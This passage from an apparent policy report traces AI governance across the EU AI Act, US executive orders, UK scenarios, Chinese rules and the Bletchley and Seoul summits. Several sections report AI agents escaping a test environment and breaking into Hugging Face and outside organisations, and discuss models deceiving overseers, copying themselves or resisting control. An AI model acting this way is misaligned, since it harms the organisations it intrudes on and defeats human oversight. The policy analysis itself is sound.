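The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and must be able to spread widely through the products built on them. Like the G7's definition of advanced AI systems, this definition changes as the technology advances. Read literally, it has the odd consequence that a model can drop out of the category because its competitors have improved, without becoming any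 safer.

The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk that follow the G7's seven risks almost phrase by phrase, and adds problems of control and of "alignment with human intent". The preamble creates no duties of its own, but it guides regulators and judges, so the G7's voluntary list gained some legal weight within a few months. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

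### Why 10^25 operations

The Commission can decide case by case whether a model has high-impact capabilities, based on test results, the size of the model and its training data, and whether it has 10,000 business users in the EU. To reduce the Commission's work, lawmakers added a presumption that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.

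A developer can work out the figure in advance. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23. One can also count from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and do useful work half the time, they reach 10^25 in 23 days.

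The case for the compute threshold begins with OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, each of which used far more compute than the last and was more capable. Developers also know the compute figure early, so regulators can ask for precautions before a model exists, whereas tests come later and companies can train for them. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model reasons "competently" will usually agree on its compute to within a factor of about two. A training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, so the threshold doesn't affect universities or most small firms.

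But the relationship between compute and ability changes over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. By the company's own figures, the model had about 37 billion active parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek still reported results on a par with GPT-4o. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model in 2026 could match GPT-4 with an eighth of the compute needed in 2023, and a threshold set at GPT-4's compute would not cover it.

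The Act's threshold can miss capable models because it counts the compute used to make a model, not the compute its users consume. Reasoning models such as o1 gain part of their ability from extra compute when they answer. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. As training runs grow, the threshold can also cover too many models. Around the time of the agreement, it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, some of them far behind the frontier.

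Compute also doesn't indicate which danger a model poses. A small protein-design model might matter more for biological weapons than a large chatbot, and it probably isn't a general-purpose model.

Most of these objections apply to relying on the compute threshold alone, which lawmakers did not do. The Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, and requires it to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. These provisions help only if the Commission keeps using them. Lawmakers could have chosen a figure other than 10^25, as the American government did in October 2023 when it set its own threshold ten times higher. The EU's figure was roughly the amount of compute used to train the best models at the time of the negotiations.

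### The same definition as the OECD, almost

The definition of an AI system went through as many drafts as the rest.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs named | Techniques named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "human-defined" | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | An annex with three groups |
| Council, December 2022 | "a given set of objectives" | The same four | Machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
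| Parliament, June 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | None |
| Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | None |

The EU and the OECD probably influenced each other's definitions of AI, since most EU governments took part in both negotiations. The usual account is that the EU copied the OECD. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* describes the Parliament as adopting the OECD's definition in February 2023 and the EU as waiting to put the revised version into the Act. That is right about the final step, but the Council had dropped "human-defined" a year before the OECD did, and its 2021 draft already described systems that "infer the way" to reach an objective. Parliament lost the word "content" by following the OECD's older list of outputs, and the word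 came back with the OECD's revision. Council negotiators discussed their last draft on 8 November 2022, and OECD delegates first met on their new definition the next day, but the drafts don't show who had the ideas first.

One difference survived: the EU kept the phrase "designed to operate", which the OECD had dropped.

When lawmakers dropped the list of techniques, they lost a simple way to tell AI from other software, and the distinction came to depend mostly on the word "infers". The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, which do not bind the courts. They treat inference as the feature that separates AI from software that only carries out rules people have written, and they exclude basic data processing, some long-established optimisation methods, simple heuristics and predictions that amount to taking an average. The spreadsheet that forecasts next month's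 sales, an awkward case under UNESCO's description, falls outside the definition if it only averages past months. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is a harder case. The guidelines exclude some uses of it, but banks use it to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list.

### Enforcement, delay and the testing dispute

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order changes, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office does this work but may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends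 at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules to 2027 and 2028, according to the Greek copyright office OPI's account of the Commission's announcement. The rules based on intended purpose, which were central to the 2021 proposal, therefore do not yet apply, while the Commission enforces rules for models that the proposal did not mention.

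The Act soon faced a case its drafters had not pictured. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October about models escaping control.

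The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The exemption goes back to the Slovenian draft of November 2021, which put systems used only for research and development outside the law. The assumption was that a system in a laboratory can't hurt anyone outside it. That was reasonable for a program that ranks job applications, which does nothing until somebody gives it applications, but it is not true of an agent that can get onto the internet by itself.

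Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case can point to the Act's plain wording. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading has some support. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the Commission has recognised that certain duties of model providers relate to the development stage. The clearest example is the duty to notify, since a developer may know months before release that a model will cross 10^25 operations.

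Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, interprets the Act's scope differently. It thinks the Act arguably covers a finished model that a company uses internally, but not the earlier experiments and training, and it is uncertain how the Act treats general-purpose models. The distinction between use and earlier development probably helps the companies here, because a security evaluation looks much more like testing than use. Their position would be weaker if the models were already on sale in the EU, since the exemption covers only the time before release.

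In early December 2026 the Commission had "only sent requests for information", according to its spokesperson, and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January. If the companies' reading prevails, a provider would have to give the EU a systemic risk assessment of the model it sells, but the Commission could do little about what the model did during the months of testing before it went on sale.

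## National documents of the United States, the United Kingdom and China

Governments that took part in the international negotiations also wrote their own AI policies. An American president can sign an order without other countries agreeing to the wording, and Chinese regulators can write binding rules for chatbots in a few months. National texts are often more specific about what AI can do, and governments can change them quickly, as the United States did in January 2025.

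### The United States, 2019 to 2023

Donald Trump signed the first executive order devoted to AI on 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Executive orders instruct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke them. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with the claim that AI "promises to drive growth", strengthen security and improve quality of life. Most of the order is about staying ahead of other countries in research. The dangers it covers are rivals acquiring American technology and harm to privacy, civil liberties and public trust. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as federal investment in AI, which told agencies what spending to count but did not describe what the technology does.

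Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its 15 members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported on 1 March 2021. Their *Final Report* says that "no comfortable historical reference" captures AI's impact on national security, because AI is not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber. The commission thought AI was already deepening the threat from cyberattacks and foreign disinformation, according to *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. It also warned that a hostile state with its own laboratories could use AI to design a deadlier pathogen.

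By October 2023 the American government was also worried about amateurs. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, the day G7 leaders welcomed their code for AI developers. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's officials gave three examples of such tasks:

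- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, presumably because users can sometimes get around them.

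The order's general definition of AI comes from a 2020 law, in which Congress copied the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". That phrase fits badly with the third example on this list, because a system that hides from people is probably not pursuing only goals they gave it. The OECD's Council dropped the phrase nine days after Biden signed the order, leaving the American text with wording that the United States, as an OECD member, had agreed to replace.

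The order also required the Department of Energy to prepare for abilities that models did not yet have, by building testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities. The tools had to cover at least nuclear, biological, chemical and energy-security threats. This clause is the closest the order comes to a forecast, though it leaves the extrapolating to the department.

### The 10^26 reporting threshold

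The order required companies to tell the government about dual-use foundation models they were training or planned to train. They had to report how they protected the training process and the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The G7 code, which was voluntary, asked developers to examine almost the same abilities.

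The Commerce Department was to decide which models and computers were large enough to report, and to update the criteria regularly. In the meantime these applied:

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with very fast connections |

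At full speed, a cluster of the listed size performs 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. If it does useful work half the time, it needs 23 days. The government would therefore learn of any machine that could train a reportable model in under a month, even if its owner had not announced plans to train one. The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models of this size.

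The general training-compute threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was ten times the EU's, and no known model had crossed it when he signed the order. The threshold therefore seemed aimed at the next generation of models, which suits a rule that only requires developers to report information.

The lower threshold for biological models addresses an objection to the EU's threshold, that a small model built for biology might be more dangerous than a large chatbot. The biological threshold is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one and about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. Compute is still a crude measure of danger, because a model trained on harmless plant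 proteins would face the same threshold as one trained on viruses.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which outside estimates put above the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The reporting requirement therefore lapsed at about the time developers began to cross the threshold. California still used the same threshold to define frontier models in a transparency law of September 2025.

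### The June 2026 order on access before release

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which drops compute as a measure. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, to test models' hacking abilities on a classified benchmark and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days come before that limited release. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement.

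The benchmark would catch a small, efficient model that is good at hacking, which a compute threshold can miss, but it cannot give the same early warning. Outsiders could calculate whether a model had passed 10^26 operations, but they cannot check it against the benchmark, which only people with clearance can see. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

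The two orders also reflect different expectations of AI in cybersecurity. In 2023 officials asked for pilot projects to see whether language models could help find and fix flaws in government software. In 2026 they wanted a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which to repair first. This suggests they expected AI to find flaws faster than people could fix them.

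The 2026 order is narrower on everything else, and doesn't deal with biological weapons, self-replication or models that evade control. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. The order mentions AI agents only as tools that criminals might use to break into computers, though in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no criminal directing them.

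By early July the government had gone beyond voluntary cooperation and required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to cooperate. The case also shows that the government took these abilities seriously enough to interrupt an American company's business, which is not evident from an order that praises light regulation.

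### The United Kingdom's 2021 strategy and 2023 white paper

DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, published Britain's ten-year *National AI Strategy* in September 2021. Most of it is about skills, investment and making the country an "AI superpower". But in the chapter on governance, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. "Non-aligned" here means pursuing goals that people do not share. Ministers also promised to work with national security bodies and researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

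The UK's National AI Strategy acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "may seem like a science fiction concept", but noted that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. It gave no date for AGI, because forecasters since the 1950s had always placed the major advance "about 20 years away". The government would concentrate on existing systems while watching for AGI and "more general AI".

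The UK's National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, gave spam filters, film recommendations, navigation apps and payment checks as examples of existing AI, and its main success story was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Each of these systems does one job. The strategy moved almost directly from such tools to artificial general intelligence (AGI), although GPT-3, released 16 months earlier, could already do many jobs. It took the long-term danger of AGI seriously but paid much less attention to the general but fallible systems that millions of people would be using within two years.

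In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the UK government published a white paper that proposed to regulate the context in which people use AI rather than particular technologies, much as the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Ministers noted that the risks of foundation models "can vary hugely" with the use, and concluded that regulators should look at the use. Three months later, members of the European Parliament started from the same fact but decided to set requirements for the models themselves.

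The British definition was more forward-looking. *The UK's New AI Proposals*, a law firm's commentary published on the legal news site JD Supra, explains that the government described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, so that the rules would cover technologies nobody had yet thought of. The government first used this description in a policy paper of July 2022, 16 months before the OECD added adaptiveness to its own definition.

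The UK government changed how it grouped AI risks within a year of its white paper. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, groups them as societal harms, misuse and autonomy. Autonomy risks come from what a system does by itself, so regulating the context of use does not address all of them. Before publishing the response, the government had hosted the AI Safety Summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

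### Scenarios for 2030, drafted in 2023 and revised in 2026

The Government Office for Science drafted its first scenarios in 2023 to inform that summit. A short version appeared in a paper for the summit that October, and the full report was published in April 2025. The report's cover is dated January 2024, and the contents page in the PDF of the 2026 edition wrongly calls it an "April 2024 report". The foreword to the same PDF gives April 2025, and the web version corrects the contents entry. The change log of DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), the science ministry's web page for the summit papers, also shows that staff added the report on 28 April 2025.

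The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the frontier of AI as of October 2023, so it does not cover reasoning models, which were already on sale when the report became public. The Office had warned that parts of the report would soon be out of date.

#### How officials built the futures

Officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are important to the future of AI and hard to predict. They gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible futures. They then compared the outcomes in pairs, 40 in all, and dropped any future that contained an implausible pair. Thirteen were left, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

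The experts chose the futures for contrast, so the mix doesn't indicate probabilities. If two of the five futures include very advanced AI, that doesn't mean the Office put the chance at 40%. Both editions leave out British government action so that departments can use the futures to test policies. In 2023 the Office deliberately included no future that was mostly benign.

For the 2026 edition the Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the uncertainties, but rewrote the evidence behind them. Most of the changes are to names and boundaries:

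| 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Capability, now including limits on compute and data |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access |
| Safety | Security |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption |
| Part of the uncertainty about use | Labour displacement |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation |

Separating jobs from adoption was the most useful change, because a country can use AI widely without losing jobs if AI mostly helps workers. The move from "safety" to "security" matches the change in American vocabulary, but here it is mainly a new label, because the low end of the scale still describes systems that act in unintended ways and evade human control.

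#### The five futures and what changed

Annex C of the 2026 report pairs each new future with its closest predecessor. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| 2026 future | AI by 2030 | AI spreads as fast as | Closest 2023 future | Changes listed in Annex C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Electrification | AI Disappoints | Access up from 1 to 2, adoption down from 2 to 1 |
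| Open Frontier | The same | The internet | AI "Wild West" | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Smartphones | None | New |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Nothing before it | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nothing before it | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 |

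The annex also contains an error, since the Slow Burn scenario itself scores access at 3. The score for Open Frontier is more misleading. A fall in capability from 3 to 1 looks as if the Office had become more sceptical about AI, but a score of 1 means the least progress officials thought plausible when they were writing, and that minimum rose a great deal between the two editions. In AI Disappoints, written in 2023, capabilities have improved "somewhat since the early 2020s". Slow Burn, from 2026, also scores 1 but describes what would have looked like rapid progress in 2023. In it, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, although it still struggles with open-ended work and needs occasional help.

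The key findings changed in the same direction. In 2023 the Office called AI capabilities in 2030 "highly uncertain". It said the risks of disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, access to harmful information and biased decisions could grow, and new ones might appear. In 2026 it warned of "serious, potentially even existential harms" without government intervention, and listed AI systems operating outside human control as one of the causes.

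Take-Off shows how the picture of a dangerous AI system changed. In the 2023 version, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the problem was uncertainty. One system may have become so generally capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses, yet the Office scored safety at 4. In Take-Off, the leading AI systems have picked up hidden goals during training, resist control and have gained influence over critical systems. Take-Off also incorporates another 2023 scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse.

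That merger removed the possibility that very advanced AI would be available to everyone, which Unpredictable Advanced AI had represented with scores of 5 for both capability and access. In 2026 AI is widely available in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed, while in Take-Off the United States controls access to the best systems. Yet according to the Office's own evidence, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about three months. If that gap held, the systems in Take-Off would have open equivalents by the end of the year. The Office would probably reply that three months matters far more when progress is fast, and that a government in an arms race would restrict downloads. Both points are reasonable, but a department planning for the worst would want to test its policies against a scenario in which everyone has very advanced AI.

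Augmented Growth is the most favourable of the five futures, with an economic boom, many new jobs and shared safety standards among allies. The Office added it to balance risks and opportunities. Participants in a small public consultation on the 2023 scenarios had found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, partly, as one would expect, because those five scenarios were chosen to include no positive future.

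### China from 2019 to 2024

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles for AI. Several, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, would fit in the OECD text. The committee also wanted AI to be controllable, meaning that people could eventually audit, supervise and trace what a system does. Unlike the OECD's 2019 principles, the committee's called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced future AI.

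China wrote rules for AI-generated content before most governments had considered doing so. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for using algorithms to generate text, images, audio or video. The rules require conspicuous labels on the output of chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person. Regulators mainly feared fraud, rumours and faked recordings, which earlier, weaker models could already produce.

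The same agency published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. The changes made in the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of July 2023, show officials learning how language models work. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which a model that predicts likely words cannot guarantee. The final text instead requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. It also requires them to work on improving the truthfulness of training data, where the draft had required them to guarantee it.

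The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. They mainly regulate the content that AI services generate. Providers must prevent material that undermines state power or promotes discrimination, respect intellectual property and keep minors from becoming dependent on the services. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The measures do not cover weapons, hacking or loss of control. They also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption rests on the same assumption as the EU's exemption for research.

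In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. It separates risks inside the technology, such as opaque models, poisoned data and stolen weights, from risks in its use. Risks in use include AI that makes it much easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that finds and exploits software flaws across many targets. The committee also considered a future in which AI might gather resources for itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to take control from people. UNESCO's members had removed the word "consciousness" from a similar passage in 2021. The committee suggested registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability but did not specify that level. A second version followed in September 2025.

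The Chinese wording on weapons and hacking is very close to the American order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and both name threats to national security, the economy and public health. Chinese experts most likely borrowed the American wording. If so, the list that the White House negotiated with seven AI companies in July 2023 reached the G7 code, the preamble of the EU's AI Act and a Chinese framework in little more than a year. The shared wording makes it easier for rivals to negotiate over these dangers, but it also means that similar warnings from Washington, Brussels and Beijing are not independent confirmation that the dangers are real.

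### Ahead of the international texts, and behind them

National documents were furthest ahead of intergovernmental ones on extreme dangers. The American commission wrote about AI and engineered pathogens two and a half years before the G7 did. Britain mentioned non-aligned AGI two years before governments discussed loss of control at the Bletchley summit. This is partly because of who was involved. Security officials and people from AI companies sat on the American commission, while the OECD left its Recommendation to a committee on digital policy and the UN kept military matters out of its resolutions on AI.

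China was early to enforce rules on generative AI. UNESCO had already asked governments in 2021 to ensure that people can recognise AI that imitates humans. China made labels on AI-generated content compulsory a year later, while the EU was still negotiating its rules.

National texts fell behind intergovernmental ones where a government had already committed to an approach. The US legal definition of AI has kept the OECD's 2019 wording because only Congress can change it. The UK's white paper based regulation on the context in which AI is used, and was published four months after EU governments agreed that general-purpose systems needed their own rules. China's 2023 measures came out of its system for controlling online content, and it took another year for a national framework to cover the dangers that the G7 listed in October 2023.

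The June 2026 order fell behind for a different reason. It leaves out dangers that the American government had already recognised. The G7 code still calls on developers to test whether their systems can help with weapons or replicate themselves. In 2023 the United States endorsed that request and required companies to report the results, but no presidential order has done so since January 2025.

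## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the first international scientific report

On 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after President Biden's order and the G7 code were issued, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park that dealt only with the most capable AI models. At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a declaration that mentions catastrophic harm. They also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, which has since become a yearly publication.

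### What British officials told the summit

Officials published two papers a week before the summit, neither of which was government policy. In the main one, DSIT defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 that meant mainly the language models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The paper did not cover powerful single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold.

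Officials thought these models could hold long conversations, write working programs, translate, do well in school and undergraduate exams, and solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The models also produced confident but false statements, lost track of long tasks and lacked information about the user's particular company or project. Developers had begun to build agents by adding a scaffold, a program that prompts a model to make a plan and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. These agents often got stuck in loops.

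The department admitted that capabilities "have appeared faster than we expected" and might be greater than tests showed. Developers test a model before release, but other people can later improve it cheaply with better prompts, tools and scaffolds, or a little extra training on good examples. A poor test result therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

Officials based their expectations on scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting the next word to the compute and data used to train it. The error had fallen along a smooth curve as developers increased compute over many orders of magnitude. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on broad tests, so average performance rises fairly predictably. Individual abilities do not improve as predictably, so officials could be confident that the next models would be better but could not know what they would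 be able to do.

They expected rapid progress to continue for several years. Keeping up the pace beyond 2030 would probably take new approaches, because otherwise developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and find more good data than the internet readily offers. They cited surveys in which the median machine learning researcher saw a more than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but added that many researchers, if not most, did not expect it within twenty years. The two statements are compatible, since a person can think something unlikely and still give it a 10% chance.

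The second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), contained the short version of the 2030 scenarios. The experts consulted for it put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The paper warned that many who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not inspect the models. The warning was fair, but a reader who followed it would also have discounted the people who knew most about the next models.

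In one of the paper's scenarios, a breakthrough in the late 2020s produces agents that work together, make their own plans and hijack data and computers to finish a task. Something similar happened earlier than in the scenario, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Those agents came from one of the large laboratories, not from open-source developers as in the scenario.

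Officials were least sure about loss of control, and described two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because it was cheaper, until taking them back became too difficult. Or AI systems might act to reduce human control, if they had both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. That disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal learned in training. DSIT reported early signs of manipulation and hacking skills, but considered them too weak to pose a significant risk. It concluded that catastrophic loss of control was "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

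### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories included China, all of the G7, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia.

Governments defined frontier AI almost as the British officials had, but added "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities. Their definition would include a protein-design model that could help someone make a pathogen.

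Most of the ideas in the declaration had already appeared in agreed texts, some of them only two days earlier.

| Idea in the Bletchley Declaration | Earlier agreed text |
|---|---|
| A separate category for the most capable general models | G7 code, 30 October 2023 |
| Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | G7 code |
| AI and disinformation | UNESCO, 2021; G7 ministers, September 2023 |
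| AI's development is hard to predict | OECD, 2019, on future applications |
| Problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" | None, though the G7 code covers self-replication |
| Potential for "catastrophic" harm | None; the worst case in the G7 code is harm to a whole city, community or field of activity |

The last two appear to be new in a text agreed between governments. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and gave as one reason that nobody fully understands these models' capabilities. They did not define "catastrophic" or say how likely such harm was. Governments that thought it unlikely could still sign, because the text committed them only to studying the risk and cooperating on it.

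The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) went a little further, describing the declaration as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". The consensus was narrower than that, because a week earlier British officials had described experts as sharply divided over loss of control. Still, the preamble of the EU's AI Act uses the phrase about alignment with human intent that governments had agreed at Bletchley.

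### Seoul and the thresholds for severe risk

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to a longer statement. The Australian government published all three as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

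At Bletchley, governments had written about risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity. In Seoul, ministers described what a dangerous model might do. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission.

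Ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. A capability is what a model can do when asked, and a propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Testers can measure a capability by giving the model a task, but to measure a propensity they need realistic situations in which the model doesn't suspect a test. With this wording, governments accepted that a model might deceive people without being told to.

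They also promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents this as the first such agreement between countries. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds. Several did, but governments did not agree on any common thresholds at the Paris summit.

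The group was also smaller than at Bletchley. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland did not join either, while Mexico and New Zealand did. More precise wording about weapons and deception may have reduced support, though countries can stay out of a statement for many reasons.

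### How 75 experts wrote the interim report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chaired the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. His team took about six months to write an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which appeared just before the Seoul summit.

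Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel, whose members included a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an official of the US Department of Commerce. The panel helped set the report's scope and commented on the full draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had final responsibility. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Bengio's team could write things that governments would not have accepted, and governments did not have to endorse them.

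The team's task was to summarise existing research on general-purpose AI, its risks and the technical methods for reducing them. It did not run its own tests, recommend policies or try to assess all of AI's benefits, and it left out narrow AI for lack of time. Because the field moves quickly, the team accepted research that had not been peer reviewed if the work described its methods clearly and dealt fairly with objections.

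The 75 contributors acknowledged that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They reported consensus on some points, for example that the AI of 2024 could not cause a loss of control. On others they set out the competing views and the reasons for each, and the report has a page at the end for differing views. This treats minority opinions fairly, but a reader who learns that "some experts" expect a slowdown cannot tell whether that means three people or half the field. The UN advisory body's poll, held the same month, did give percentages.

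### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress

The contributors could not agree on how fast AI would improve, even in the near future. According to the interim report, experts variously supported the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The main dispute was whether more compute, more data and refinements of existing techniques would be enough to make models reliable and factually accurate, or whether that would take new breakthroughs.

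Those who expected slow progress thought further advances would require breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict. They could point to the dispute over whether larger models had become any better at causal reasoning, and to shortages of data, chips, money and local electricity.

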